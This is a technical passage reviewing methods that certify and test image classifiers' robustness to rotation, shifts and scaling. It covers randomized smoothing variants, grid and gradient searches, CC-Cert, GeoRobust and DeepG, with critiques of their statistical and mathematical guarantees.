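Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, short for Transformation-Specific Smoothing, sort transformations by how they combine. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice gives the same picture as applying it once with another parameter, which a known formula supplies. Gaussian blur qualifies, because blurring with variance α and then with variance β equals blurring with variance α + β. So does a change of brightness b followed by a contrast factor e^k, which turns a pixel value x into e^k(x + b). Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

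e^(k₁+k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)·b₂),

which has the same form again. The contrast parameters add up, but the second brightness change shrinks or grows with the first contrast change, so the certificate needs a correction.

For resolvable transformations, the certified model classifies an input by a vote over random transformation parameters. The guarantee is exact except for the estimate of the vote, for which Li and colleagues use 100,000 samples. They also adapt the noise to the transformation. Blur can only increase, so an exponential distribution, which has no negative values, suits it better than a Gaussian. With a vote share of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1, the certified blur parameter rises from 1.28 with Gaussian noise to 1.61 with exponential noise.

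They also count translation as resolvable if mirrored content fills the edge, and report a certified accuracy of 50.0% on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels. The row of five pixels above is a counterexample, since mirroring does not restore pixels that have left the frame. Strictly, their formula applies only if content that leaves one side re-enters on the other, and a shift of 100 pixels pushes almost half of a 224-pixel image out of the frame.

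Certifying against whole-pixel shifts does not require sampling. About 31,400 such shifts lie within 100 pixels, fewer than the 100,000 random shifts used in the vote. Running the network on every whole-pixel shift in that range gives an exact certificate for the network itself, however the edge left empty by the shift is filled. Li and colleagues tried this kind of enumeration on their own trained networks and certified 43.2%.

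### Covering a range of angles with certified balls

Rotation and scaling are not resolvable because they interpolate between pixel values. Li and colleagues call them differentially resolvable, meaning that a resolvable transformation can turn one version of the image into another. Here, that transformation is addition. For example, the image rotated by 10.1 degrees equals the image rotated by 10 degrees plus some difference in pixel values.

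This leads to a different certified model, which adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, as the standard method does, but draws no random angles. The angles form a fixed, evenly spaced grid, although the paper describes its choice of them as stratified sampling.

The rotated versions of a picture form a curve in the space of all images, and the proof covers that curve with balls. Li and colleagues rotate the picture to each angle on a grid and use pixel-noise smoothing to certify an ℓ2 radius around each result. Let R be the smallest of these radii, and let M be the largest distance from any point on the curve to the nearest grid picture. If M < R and every grid picture gets the right class, then every picture on the curve lies inside a certified ball and also gets the right class. Because R is the smallest radius, a weak vote at a single grid angle is enough to lose the certificate.

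Computing M involves infinitely many angles, so Li and colleagues bound it. Between neighbouring grid angles they place a second, finer grid and compute the squared distance to the two grid pictures at each fine angle. If h is the gap between fine angles and L limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle, then between two fine angles the squared distance can exceed the average of its two end values by at most L·h/2. Their formula allows L·h, which is larger and so also valid.

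L is computed from the image itself. Each pixel contributes twice the product of its distance from the centre, the largest contrast its source location crosses as the image rotates, and the largest pixel value it meets there. Pixels far from the centre count for more because a rotation moves their source locations further.

Suppose the squared distances at two neighbouring fine angles are 0.50 and 0.54, and L·h = 0.04. The squared distance between those angles is at most 0.52 + 0.04 = 0.56, so the distance is at most 0.75. If no other interval gives a larger bound and the pixel noise has σ = 0.5, a certificate requires only that the vote share exceed Φ(0.75/0.5), or 93.3%, at every grid angle.

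Using two grids saves a great deal of computation because the fine grid only requires rotating and comparing images. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 556 grid angles and 200 fine angles per interval, the program compared about 110,000 rotated images but ran the smoothed classifier on only 556 of them. Computing the bound took less than two seconds with ten parallel processes. The bound depends only on the image, so it can be used for any network.

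The bound between angles is deterministic, so statistical error comes only from the votes at the grid angles. Li and colleagues divide the permitted error of 0.1% equally among these angles. However, their algorithm draws the noisy copies in batches, recomputes the confidence bound after each batch and stops at the first success. The stated confidence holds only if the bound is computed once. If it were computed 25 times per angle, the provable limit on the total error would be 2.5%. The early-stopping procedures that Voráček published in 2024 address this problem.

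Like the distributional guarantee of Fischer and colleagues, the certificate covers rotated versions of a given clean image, but it does not work backwards from an image that is already rotated.

### The ImageNet result of 2021

For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of 500 ImageNet test pictures. The smoothed classifier was right on 46.2% of unaltered pictures, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. They describe this as the first non-trivial certificate at this scale that covers every angle in the range. The table gives their main results for rotation and scaling:

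| Dataset and change | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 83.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 82.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 79.8% | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the certified model was also far more robust in practice. Attacks with rotations of up to 30 degrees reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 21.4%. On ImageNet the certified model had no such advantage. The ordinary network still classified 37.0% of pictures correctly under the rotation attack and 49.8% under the scaling attack, compared with the certified model's 36.4%. The certified model needs strong pixel noise to cover the gaps between angles on large pictures, and this noise reduces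 accuracy more than the attacks do. The ImageNet model therefore provides a proof of robustness but no clear improvement against known attacks.

The proof is also slow, taking 39 minutes on average to certify one ImageNet image against rotation on one graphics card. The method can cover small deviations from an exact rotation. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% and an ℓ2 change of 0.05 reduced certified accuracy only from 30.4% to 26.6%.

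### Extensions to more transformations

Later methods have mainly widened the range of transformations that smoothing can handle. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) covers changes without a simple formula, such as zoom blur and pixelation. It trains a second network, the surrogate, to imitate the transformation. The surrogate encodes the picture and the transformation's parameter separately, adds the two codes, and turns the sum into the altered picture. The smoothed classifier adds noise to the parameter and to the code inside the surrogate. The noise inside the surrogate accounts for the part of the transformation that does not compose into a single transformation of the same kind, much as pixel noise accounts for interpolation error in the method of Fischer and colleagues.

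On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified 44.6% of images against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, for which earlier methods gave no certificates. They certified 65.6% against rotations of up to 10 degrees and 54.3% against scaling, compared with 70.6% and 58.8% for TSS. They suggest that the bound in TSS is tighter because Li and colleagues derived it specifically for rotation.

The theorem is exact for the surrogate, apart from the usual sampling error in the votes. For the real transformation, the radius shrinks by a factor of 1 − Aε, where ε bounds the surrogate's error and A depends on the surrogate's slopes. The certificate is therefore guaranteed only if ε bounds the error for every parameter in the range. The radius also depends on a maximum over all parameters, and it comes out too large if a numerical search misses that maximum.

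In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) certify robustness to combinations of resolvable transformations. They bound how fast the vote share can change with the transformation parameters, and integrate this bound along the path from the original image to the transformed one. For a single additive parameter with Gaussian noise, this reproduces the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). For more complicated combinations, they estimate the bound numerically from random samples. The stated 99.9% confidence covers the vote count but not the error in this estimate, although they show that the curves they use stabilize as the number of samples grows.

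The gain is clearest for combined transformations. For brightness changes of up to 0.2 together with shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, they certified 46% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 2% for TSS. For shifts alone they report 49% against 28%, but that comparison understates TSS's performance. The TSS paper reports 50.0% for all shifts within 100 pixels, which includes every shift in the 56-pixel comparison, since the longest of those is 79 pixels along the diagonal.

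The number of samples may explain part of the discrepancy. Korzh and colleagues draw 1,000 copies per picture, and Li and colleagues draw 100,000. At the noise level used in TSS, 30 pixels, a unanimous vote certifies shifts of at most 74 pixels with 1,000 copies and 114 pixels with 100,000. Both methods also assume that shifts combine exactly, so the border problem affects both.

Neither of these methods improves on the 30.4% for ImageNet rotations. Hao and colleagues report no ImageNet results, and the method of Korzh and colleagues excludes rotations because they are not resolvable.

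### Noise shaped by neighbouring pictures

All these methods need a named transformation. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, instead take the directions of change from data. For each input x, they find the 500 most similar training examples and compute their covariance, which describes how they differ from one another. They then add Gaussian noise that is large in directions where these neighbours vary a lot and zero where they do not vary. On portraits, the noisy copies show altered smiles, eyes and skin tones rather than grain.

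The certificate follows from a change of coordinates. Dividing each direction by the neighbours' standard deviation in that direction turns the shaped noise into ordinary Gaussian noise, and the standard formula gives a ball of radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p). In the original coordinates, this ball is an ellipsoid around x that extends r√λ in a direction where the neighbours have variance λ.

Niazi and colleagues compared shaped noise with ordinary noise on detecting smiles in celebrity portraits, on labelling each pixel of a face by its part, and on ImageNet classification from a list of learned visual concepts. Certified accuracy was:

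| σ | Smiles, ordinary | Smiles, shaped | Face parts, ordinary | Face parts, shaped | Concepts, ordinary | Concepts, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 93% | 92% | 94.3% | 95.1% | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 92% | 92.8% | 94.7% | 64.0% | 68.1% |
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 92% | 26.9% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 86% | 27.0% | 67.8% | 0.0% | 47.2% |

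Shaped noise also gave better results than ordinary noise in further tests. At σ = 0.5, the certified overlap between predicted and true face parts was 57.4% with shaped noise and 5.4% with ordinary noise. When matching captions to pictures, the model ranked the right caption first in 41.5% of cases with shaped noise at σ = 0.1, and in 3.1% with ordinary noise. The caption figures measure performance under noise and are not certificates.

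The main results use only 100 test examples, so the 86% result for smiles has a margin of error of about seven points. Each certificate also uses only 100 noisy copies, which caps the radius at 1.5σ even when the vote is unanimous. In the classification tasks, any positive radius counts as certified, so 66 of 100 votes are enough to certify an example, though with a radius close to zero.

The comparison also favours shaped noise because Niazi and colleagues did not retrain the networks on noisy pictures, and ordinary smoothing performs badly without such training. By σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing returned "no smile" for every picture, which accounts for the constant 45%.

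The same σ produces very different amounts of ordinary and shaped noise. In one concept example at σ = 1, ordinary noise moved the input by an ℓ2 distance of 90.3 and shaped noise moved it by 5.2. Ordinary noise has about that smaller length at σ = 0.06, and at σ = 0.05 it certified 64.0%, compared with 47.2% for shaped noise at σ = 1. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge that equal σ does not mean equal noise, but report that tests with matched noise lengths still favour directions taken from the neighbours.

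The certified model classifies by a vote under random noise, and the shape of that noise stays fixed as computed at x. For this model, the formula and the ellipsoid are exact, but the vote share is a statistical estimate. A deployed system, however, would look up new neighbours for each picture it receives. The noise for an altered picture z would then have a different shape, so z would in effect be classified by a different model, which the certificate for x does not cover.

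The ellipsoid is also smaller than it looks from the noisy portraits. The 500 neighbours vary in at most 499 directions. If the method keeps all 499 directions, a typical neighbour lies about one standard deviation away in each, for a total distance of √499 ≈ 22 in the rescaled coordinates. At σ = 1 the noisy copies are also about that far from the original, but the certified radius is at most 1.5, so the proof covers at most about a fifteenth of the distance to a typical neighbour.

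The ellipsoid alone gives no guarantee for a named transformation such as a 10-degree rotation. It extends in only 499 directions, while even a small colour picture has 3,072 values. A rotated copy of x almost certainly differs from x in some other direction as well, so it lies outside the certified set however large the radius is. Aligned portraits make this worse, since few neighbours show a tilted head. Niazi and colleagues say that natural photographs need further research because objects shift within the frame. Adding rotated copies of x to the neighbours would bring those exact angles into the space spanned by the ellipsoid's directions, though not necessarily within the radius, and the curve of rotated pictures would still leave that space between those angles.

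## Testing with transformed images

The most direct way to test a network under rotation is to rotate some images and check its answers. This requires no smoothing, and it tests the network that a system runs rather than a vote over the network's answers on altered copies of an image. The meaning of the result depends on how the tester chooses the transformations.

### Four ways to choose the transformations

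Suppose a network misclassifies a picture at 5% of the angles between −30 and 30 degrees. A test at one random angle then has a 5% chance of finding an error. Repeating the test over many pictures measures average accuracy, the share of correct answers when the angles follow a stated distribution. This is the relevant figure for a user whose camera tilts randomly with the same distribution.

A worst-of-k test applies k random transformations to each picture and counts the picture as correct only if the network classifies all k versions correctly. If the network fails on 5% of a picture's transformations, ten draws reveal the weakness with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%, and a hundred draws with probability 99.4%. The share of pictures counted as correct estimates how often the network withstands an attacker who has k random tries.

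Grid search tests the network on images transformed with every combination of evenly spaced parameter values. The result is exact for those transformations and involves no randomness, but the search can miss a band of failing angles that lies between two grid points. Each additional parameter also multiplies the number of combinations to test.

Gradient search starts at a random transformation and changes its parameters step by step in the direction that raises the network's error fastest. It shows only whether local steps from that starting point lead to a failure. Unlike the other tests, it needs access to the network's gradients.

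As with attacks on pixel values, the accuracy that remains after any of these searches is only an upper bound on the share of test images that the network classifies correctly over the whole range of transformations.

### Grid search against gradient search

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared the four tests on standard networks of the time. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of about 10% of the picture's size in each direction. This meant 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Their grid had 31 angles and 5 positions in each direction, or 775 transformations per picture, and their gradient search took 200 steps. Accuracy was:

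| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random draw | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as one randomly chosen transformation. This surprised researchers used to pixel changes, for which gradient search reliably finds nearly the worst case. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error against angle and shift and found many low peaks, where a gradient search gets stuck. On MNIST they also found large flat regions, which give the search no direction to follow. The angles at which an ImageNet network misclassifies an image often form several separate ranges, so the network can be wrong at 8 degrees, right at 12 and wrong again at 20.

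The CIFAR-10 column also shows that failures cluster in certain pictures. If every picture had the same 60.9% chance of surviving a draw, only 0.7% would survive ten draws, but 20.1% did. Some pictures therefore withstand nearly all transformations, while others fail under many of them.

Lost image content does not explain the failures. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on pictures placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Training against small pixel changes raised accuracy under grid search only from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10, and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST.

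Training on randomly rotated and shifted images greatly improved accuracy under grid search on CIFAR-10, to 58.9%, but barely improved it on ImageNet, where it reached 32.9%. Drawing ten transformations of each training image and training on the one with the largest error raised accuracy to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Adding a vote over random transformations at test time brought the best results to 82% and 56%. All of these figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because the grid search tests only one angle every two degrees.

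### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests mostly concern vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, applied small changes to pictures from NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs. They shifted each picture sideways by up to 16 pixels in steps of four, with content re-entering at the opposite edge. They also rotated it by 30 degrees in either direction, on an enlarged frame that cut nothing off, and shrank it by 10%. The table gives the share of trials in which the answer changed and the share of pictures for which it changed at least once:

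| Model | Shifts, trials | Shifts, pictures | Rotations, trials | Rotations, pictures | Shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% | 8% |
| InternVL | 5% | 14% | 12% | 21% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 16% | 27% | 2% |

GPT-4o kept its answer in 92% of shift trials, but for nearly a fifth of the pictures, at least one of eight shifts changed it. The first figure is an average over all trials, while the second comes from searching each picture's shifts for any that changes the answer. In one case, shifting a picture by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from "yes" to "no". The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash come from only 560 pictures, and newer models have since replaced both.

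Rotating a picture can change the correct answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?", so a changed answer is not always a mistake. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore separated questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, and rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

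Average accuracy can hide most of this instability. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that shifting the images given to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. The net loss was only 76 right answers, although 1,312 answers had changed. Shifts changed the answer at least once for 16.8% of pictures and rotations for 16.6%, close to the figures for the older models above. The larger models tested were more accurate but no more stable.

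Rotation is far from the most harmful geometric change for these models. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) measured average accuracy under 133 settings of noise, blur, distortion and other changes in *VLM-RobustBench*. On MMBench, a general test of visual questions, nine open models answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly with unaltered pictures. Flipping the picture vertically, which gives an upside-down mirror image, lowered accuracy by 10.3 percentage points on average, and strong elastic distortion, which bends the content locally, lowered it by 23 to 29 points depending on the model. Ordinary rotation was not among the five most harmful changes on this test for any of the nine models at any severity. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test that depends less on the picture, rotation was among the five most harmful changes for several models, including Molmo2-8B, which lost 3.4 points under strong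 rotation. Each setting used one fixed version of every picture, so these results describe averages and do not show how accurate the models are at the worst angle.

Ordinary classifiers still lose accuracy on transformed images. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), the accuracy of all tested convolutional networks fell steadily as the rotation angle rose from 0 to 20 degrees. Averaging a network's features over all positions made it more robust to shifts, but not significantly more robust to rotation or scaling.

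### What 299 successes prove

Suppose a network classifies a picture correctly at 299 random angles between −30 and 30 degrees. If it failed at 1% of angles or more, it would pass all 299 draws with a probability of at most

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the network fails at less than 1% of angles. This is again the Clopper–Pearson bound, applied to the network's failures instead of a smoothed classifier's votes. Showing that the network fails at less than one angle in 10,000 requires about 30,000 draws without a failure.

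The statement holds only for angles drawn from the tested distribution, which here is uniform. If a camera mostly tilts by 25 to 30 degrees, the network's failure rate can be several times higher.

The result also gives no assurance about the worst angle. One per cent of a 60-degree range is 0.6 degrees, so the network could still fail across a band nearly that wide. There is a 95% chance that all 299 draws would miss a band 0.01 degrees wide, and an attacker who found it could use it every time. Engstrom and colleagues found that most pictures fail at only a few of the grid's transformations, so small failing sets are also common in practice.

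### CC-Cert

In *CC-Cert*, Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) certify, without smoothing, that a network keeps the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε under a random transformation. They aim to prove much smaller limits on the probability of failure from a few thousand random draws.

The method uses the size of the change in the network's scores, and not only whether the answer changed. Let Z be the largest change in any class probability when the picture is transformed, and let d be half the lead of the top class on the original picture. By the margin argument, the answer stays the same whenever Z is below d. The probability of a larger change satisfies

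P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td)

for every positive t, where E denotes the average over random transformations. The reason is that e^(tZ) is at least e^(td) whenever Z reaches d, so its average is at least e^(td) times the probability of that event. This is the Chernoff–Cramér bound. If Z is always 0.1 and d is 0.3, choosing t = 20 gives e^(−4), or about 2%, while t = 100 gives e^(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

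Nobody knows the true average, so Pautov and colleagues estimate it. They draw 30 batches of 200 transformations, compute the bound for each batch with the best of 500 values of t, take the largest result and divide it by 0.9. Their theorem assumes that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its mean. One batch then falls below 90% of the true mean with a probability of at most

1/(1 + 200 × 0.1²) = 1/3,

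and all 30 do so with a probability of at most 3⁻³⁰, which is negligible. The theorem treats t as fixed, however, while the algorithm chooses it separately for each batch after seeing the draws.

The assumption about the standard deviation matters more. Suppose Z is 0.1 at almost every angle but 0.9 at one angle in 100,000, where the network fails. There is a 94% chance that all 6,000 draws miss the failing angles. If they do, the computed bound is near 2 × 10⁻⁹ for t = 100, and smaller for larger t, although the true failure rate can be 10⁻⁵. The standard deviation at t = 100 is about 316 times the mean, but this can't be seen from the draws. Counting successes doesn't require this assumption, but 6,000 successes only limit the failure rate to 0.05% at 95% confidence.

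On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, a normally trained network classified 73.4% of images correctly at all 20 grid angles. CC-Cert certified 71.0% at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 64.6% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. For scaling combined with brightness changes, it certified 10.4% even at ε = 10⁻¹⁰, slightly more than the 10.2% that passed the grid test. If both tests used the same 500 images, at least one certified image failed the grid test. A bound on probability allows this in principle, because a grid may include extreme corners of the range that random draws almost never reach.

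Pautov and colleagues leave the worst transformation to future work. Researchers still use their method. For example, *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) uses it to assess compressed networks.

### How a grid becomes a proof

A grid test can cover the angles between its points if something limits how fast the network's scores change. Let the lead be the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival, and suppose it changes by at most L per degree. If the grid angles are h degrees apart and include both ends of the range, every angle is within h/2 of a tested one. The lead can therefore fall by at most Lh/2 before the next tested angle is closer. If it exceeds

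Lh/2

at every grid angle, it is positive everywhere in the range, and the network is right at every angle.

With L = 0.4 and h = 0.5°, the required lead is 0.4 × 0.5/2 = 0.1. A range of −30 to 30 degrees has 121 grid angles, so running the network 121 times proves robustness for the whole range if the lead is above 0.1 each time. If the lead is 0.15 at two neighbouring angles, it is at least 0.05 halfway between them.

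A slightly weaker condition is enough, namely that the leads a and b at each pair of neighbouring angles sum to more than Lh, because the lead between those angles cannot fall below (a + b − Lh)/2. With Lh = 0.20, a lead of 0.08 fails the simple rule, but if the neighbours on both sides have leads of 0.20, the lead in between is at least (0.08 + 0.20 − 0.20)/2 = 0.04. Where the weaker condition also fails, the tester can halve the spacing locally instead of refining the whole grid.

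The proof is deterministic and applies to the network without smoothing, but it needs a proved value of L. In TSS, Li and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the distance between rotated pictures, where they could compute the constant from the picture alone. Here L also depends on the network. One valid value of L is the rate at which the pixels change per degree times the Lipschitz constant of the network's lead, but for large networks the provable values of that Lipschitz constant are usually far too high.

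Suppose the true L is 0.4 but the provable one is 16, which is 40 times larger, the gap that Tsuzuku and colleagues found for one ordinary network. A required lead of 0.1 then needs a spacing of 0.0125 degrees and 4,801 runs, which is still practical. Including shifts makes the number of runs impractical. A grid with 121 angles and 13 positions in each direction has 20,449 points, and making it 40 times finer in all three parameters takes about 1.1 billion runs per picture.

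### GeoRobust's search

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, which concentrates its runs where the lead is low. It builds on DIRECT, a 1993 optimization algorithm that searches for a function's minimum without needing the function's Lipschitz constant.

DIRECT treats the parameter ranges as a box, tests the centre, and repeatedly cuts boxes into thirds. For angles between −20 and 20 degrees, it first tests 0, −13.3 and 13.3 degrees. If the leads there are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, it divides the third around 13.3 degrees and tests 8.9 and 17.8 degrees. If the leads at these new angles are 0.3 and 0.1, it next divides the small interval around 17.8 degrees, which has the lowest lead overall, and the large interval around −13.3 degrees, which has the lowest lead of the large intervals.

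The search generally divides a box if, for some possible Lipschitz constant, the box could contain a lower value than any other. Small constants favour the boxes with the lowest tested leads and large constants favour the biggest boxes, so the search refines known weak spots without ignoring the rest of the range. Wang and colleagues divide additional promising boxes in each round because a graphics card can process many transformed pictures at once.

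GeoRobust classified a ResNet50, a common ImageNet network, as robust on 46% of pictures for rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scaling by up to 10%. It needed about 1,300 runs and 4.5 seconds per picture, compared with 100,000 runs and 251 seconds for grid search, which gave the same percentage. A test with 8,000 random draws found no failure on 49% of pictures.

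Wang and colleagues then tested 18 ImageNet networks against the same combination of changes. Six of them show the spread:

| Network | Right on unaltered pictures | Right at the worst transformation found | Reported as verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| Vision transformer | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large vision transformer | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
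| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

They conclude that larger networks tend to be more robust and that depth helps more than width. But ResNet152 did slightly worse than the smaller ResNet101, and the basic BEiT model scored 56.4% under the worst transformation found, beating a vision transformer more than four times its size. The networks also differ in design and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

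### An estimated Lipschitz constant

The middle column of results is a sound upper bound, because each failure is a real transformed image that anyone can check. The "verified" column would require a proof that no worse transformation exists, and GeoRobust doesn't provide one.

Wang and colleagues prove that bilinear interpolation limits how fast the transformed image changes as the parameters change. They assume, citing other work, that the network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but do not compute its value. With this assumption, they can show that the search eventually comes as close as desired to the lowest lead, but not how close it is when it stops.

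By their convergence theorem, the lowest lead found after T rounds with n parameters exceeds the true minimum by less than K·(T + 1)^(−1/n), where K is the Lipschitz constant when each parameter range has length 1. With four parameters and the 150 rounds allowed in the ImageNet tests, this bound is 0.285K. If the lead can change by 0.4 per degree, K is at least 0.4 × 40 = 16 over a 40-degree range. The bound is then at least about 4.6, which is too loose to be useful for scores between 0 and 1.

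GeoRobust calculates its lower bound from the tested points. It takes the lowest lead found and subtracts the steepest slope observed so far multiplied by the distance from the centre of the box where that lead was found to its corner, measured along the sides. A picture counts as verified if the result is positive.

The observed slope can only underestimate the true constant. If the lead is 0.3 at every tested angle, the steepest observed slope is zero and the formula returns 0.3, even if the lead drops to −0.2 in a narrow band between two tested angles. The formula also covers only the box with the lowest tested lead. A larger box with a higher lead at its centre may contain the true minimum, and Wang and colleagues state that the bound depends on finding the right box.

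In a comparison on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 30 degrees, GeoRobust reported 66.4% of images as verified, and TSS reported 63.6%. The TSS figure is a statistical certificate for a smoothed classifier, while the GeoRobust figure is an estimate for the network without smoothing. A grid search over 2,000 angles also gave 66.4%, which makes the estimate plausible but does not prove robustness at angles between the grid points.

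The search would become a proof if it used a proved constant instead of the observed slope and checked every remaining box instead of only the best one. The boxes would then work like a grid with uneven spacing. For large networks, most of the boxes would have to be tiny because the available constants are loose. Methods that enclose each pixel between linear bounds and pass these bounds through the network do not need one constant that holds everywhere.

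## Mathematical bounds on every transformed image in a range

A verifier can compute a region that contains every rotation of the image within a range of angles, then prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in that region. The certificate applies to the network itself, without smoothing, and holds with certainty.

The region that encloses every rotated image in the range has to be simple enough to calculate with, so it also contains images that no rotation produces. If the network classifies every image in the region correctly, it is correct at every angle in the range. If the proof fails, the cause may be a real rotated image or one of the extra ones. A tighter region contains fewer extra images, so more proofs succeed, but it usually takes longer to compute.

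### One pixel between two lines

The pixel at (3, 1) in the earlier rotation example had the value 60 before the rotation and 132.5 after a turn of 10 degrees. Its source location stays among the same four neighbours during the whole turn, and the interpolation formula reduces to

p(θ) = 260 − 200 cos θ + 400 sin θ.

The simplest enclosure is an interval. Between 0 and 10 degrees, the value lies between 60 and 132.5. This interval is correct, but it allows 130 at 1 degree, where the true value is 67.

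Two parallel lines bound this curve much more tightly because it is almost straight. With θ in degrees, the curve stays below the line 60 + 7.25θ, but never by more than 0.7 grey levels. At any given angle, the lines leave an uncertainty of 0.7 grey levels, compared with 72.5 for the interval.

Intervals also lose the connection between pixels. Suppose a second pixel rises from 40 to 110 over the same range and stays between the lines 40 + 7θ − 0.7 and 40 + 7θ. The network's first layer subtracts it from the first pixel. With intervals, the difference can be anything from 60 − 110 = −50 to 132.5 − 40 = 92.5, because the calculation combines the first pixel's value at 0 degrees with the second pixel's value at 10. With lines, both bounds contain the same angle, and most of it cancels. The difference is at least

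(60 + 7.25θ − 0.7) − (40 + 7θ) = 19.3 + 0.25θ

and at most 20.7 + 0.25θ, so it lies between 19.3 and 23.2 over the whole range. The lines prove that the first pixel stays brighter than the second, and the intervals don't.

### From pixels to class scores

Many image networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A weighted sum of linear bounds is also a linear bound, as in the subtraction above. The bounds also stay linear after ReLU if its input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative.

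If the sign of a ReLU's input is uncertain, the verifier also encloses the ReLU between two lines. For an input z between −1 and 3, the output is at least z and at most 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0, these bounds allow an output of 0.75, although the real output is 0. Each such neuron adds some slack, which later layers can amplify.

At the last layer, the verifier has a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of every other class. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, the network classifies the image correctly at every angle in the range. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used verifiers, work this way.

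Such a verifier is incomplete because of the slack. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that it usually fails more often for deeper networks and larger sets of changes.

### DeepG: fitting a line and shifting it

Finding good lines is harder when the source location crosses the pixel grid, which puts kinks in the curve. An earlier method by Singh and colleagues used intervals to pass the range of angles through each step of the rotation, and lost precision at every step. DeepG, the system Balunović, Baader and colleagues present in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), treats the whole transformation as one function of its parameters and bounds that function directly.

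Their example is one pixel of a handwritten digit, for rotations between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few random angles. Among all lines that stay at or below these samples, it then picks the one with the smallest average gap, which is a standard linear programming problem. Here the answer is 1.07 − 0.9φ:

| Angle φ in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
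|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.9φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Shifted line, 0.97 − 0.9φ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The fitted line is not yet a valid lower bound. At angle 0 it equals 1.07, but no pixel value can exceed 1. DeepG must therefore determine how far the line rises above the curve anywhere in the range, including at angles it did not sample.

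Let e(φ) be the line minus the pixel value, so that a positive e is a violation. If e has Lipschitz constant L, then on a piece of the range with centre m and half-width h, it is at most

e(m) + L·h.

The same grid argument applies here to the error at one pixel instead of the network's lead. DeepG obtains L by using interval arithmetic to bound the slope of e over all angles in the piece at once. L depends only on the picture, the transformation and the fitted line, not on the network.

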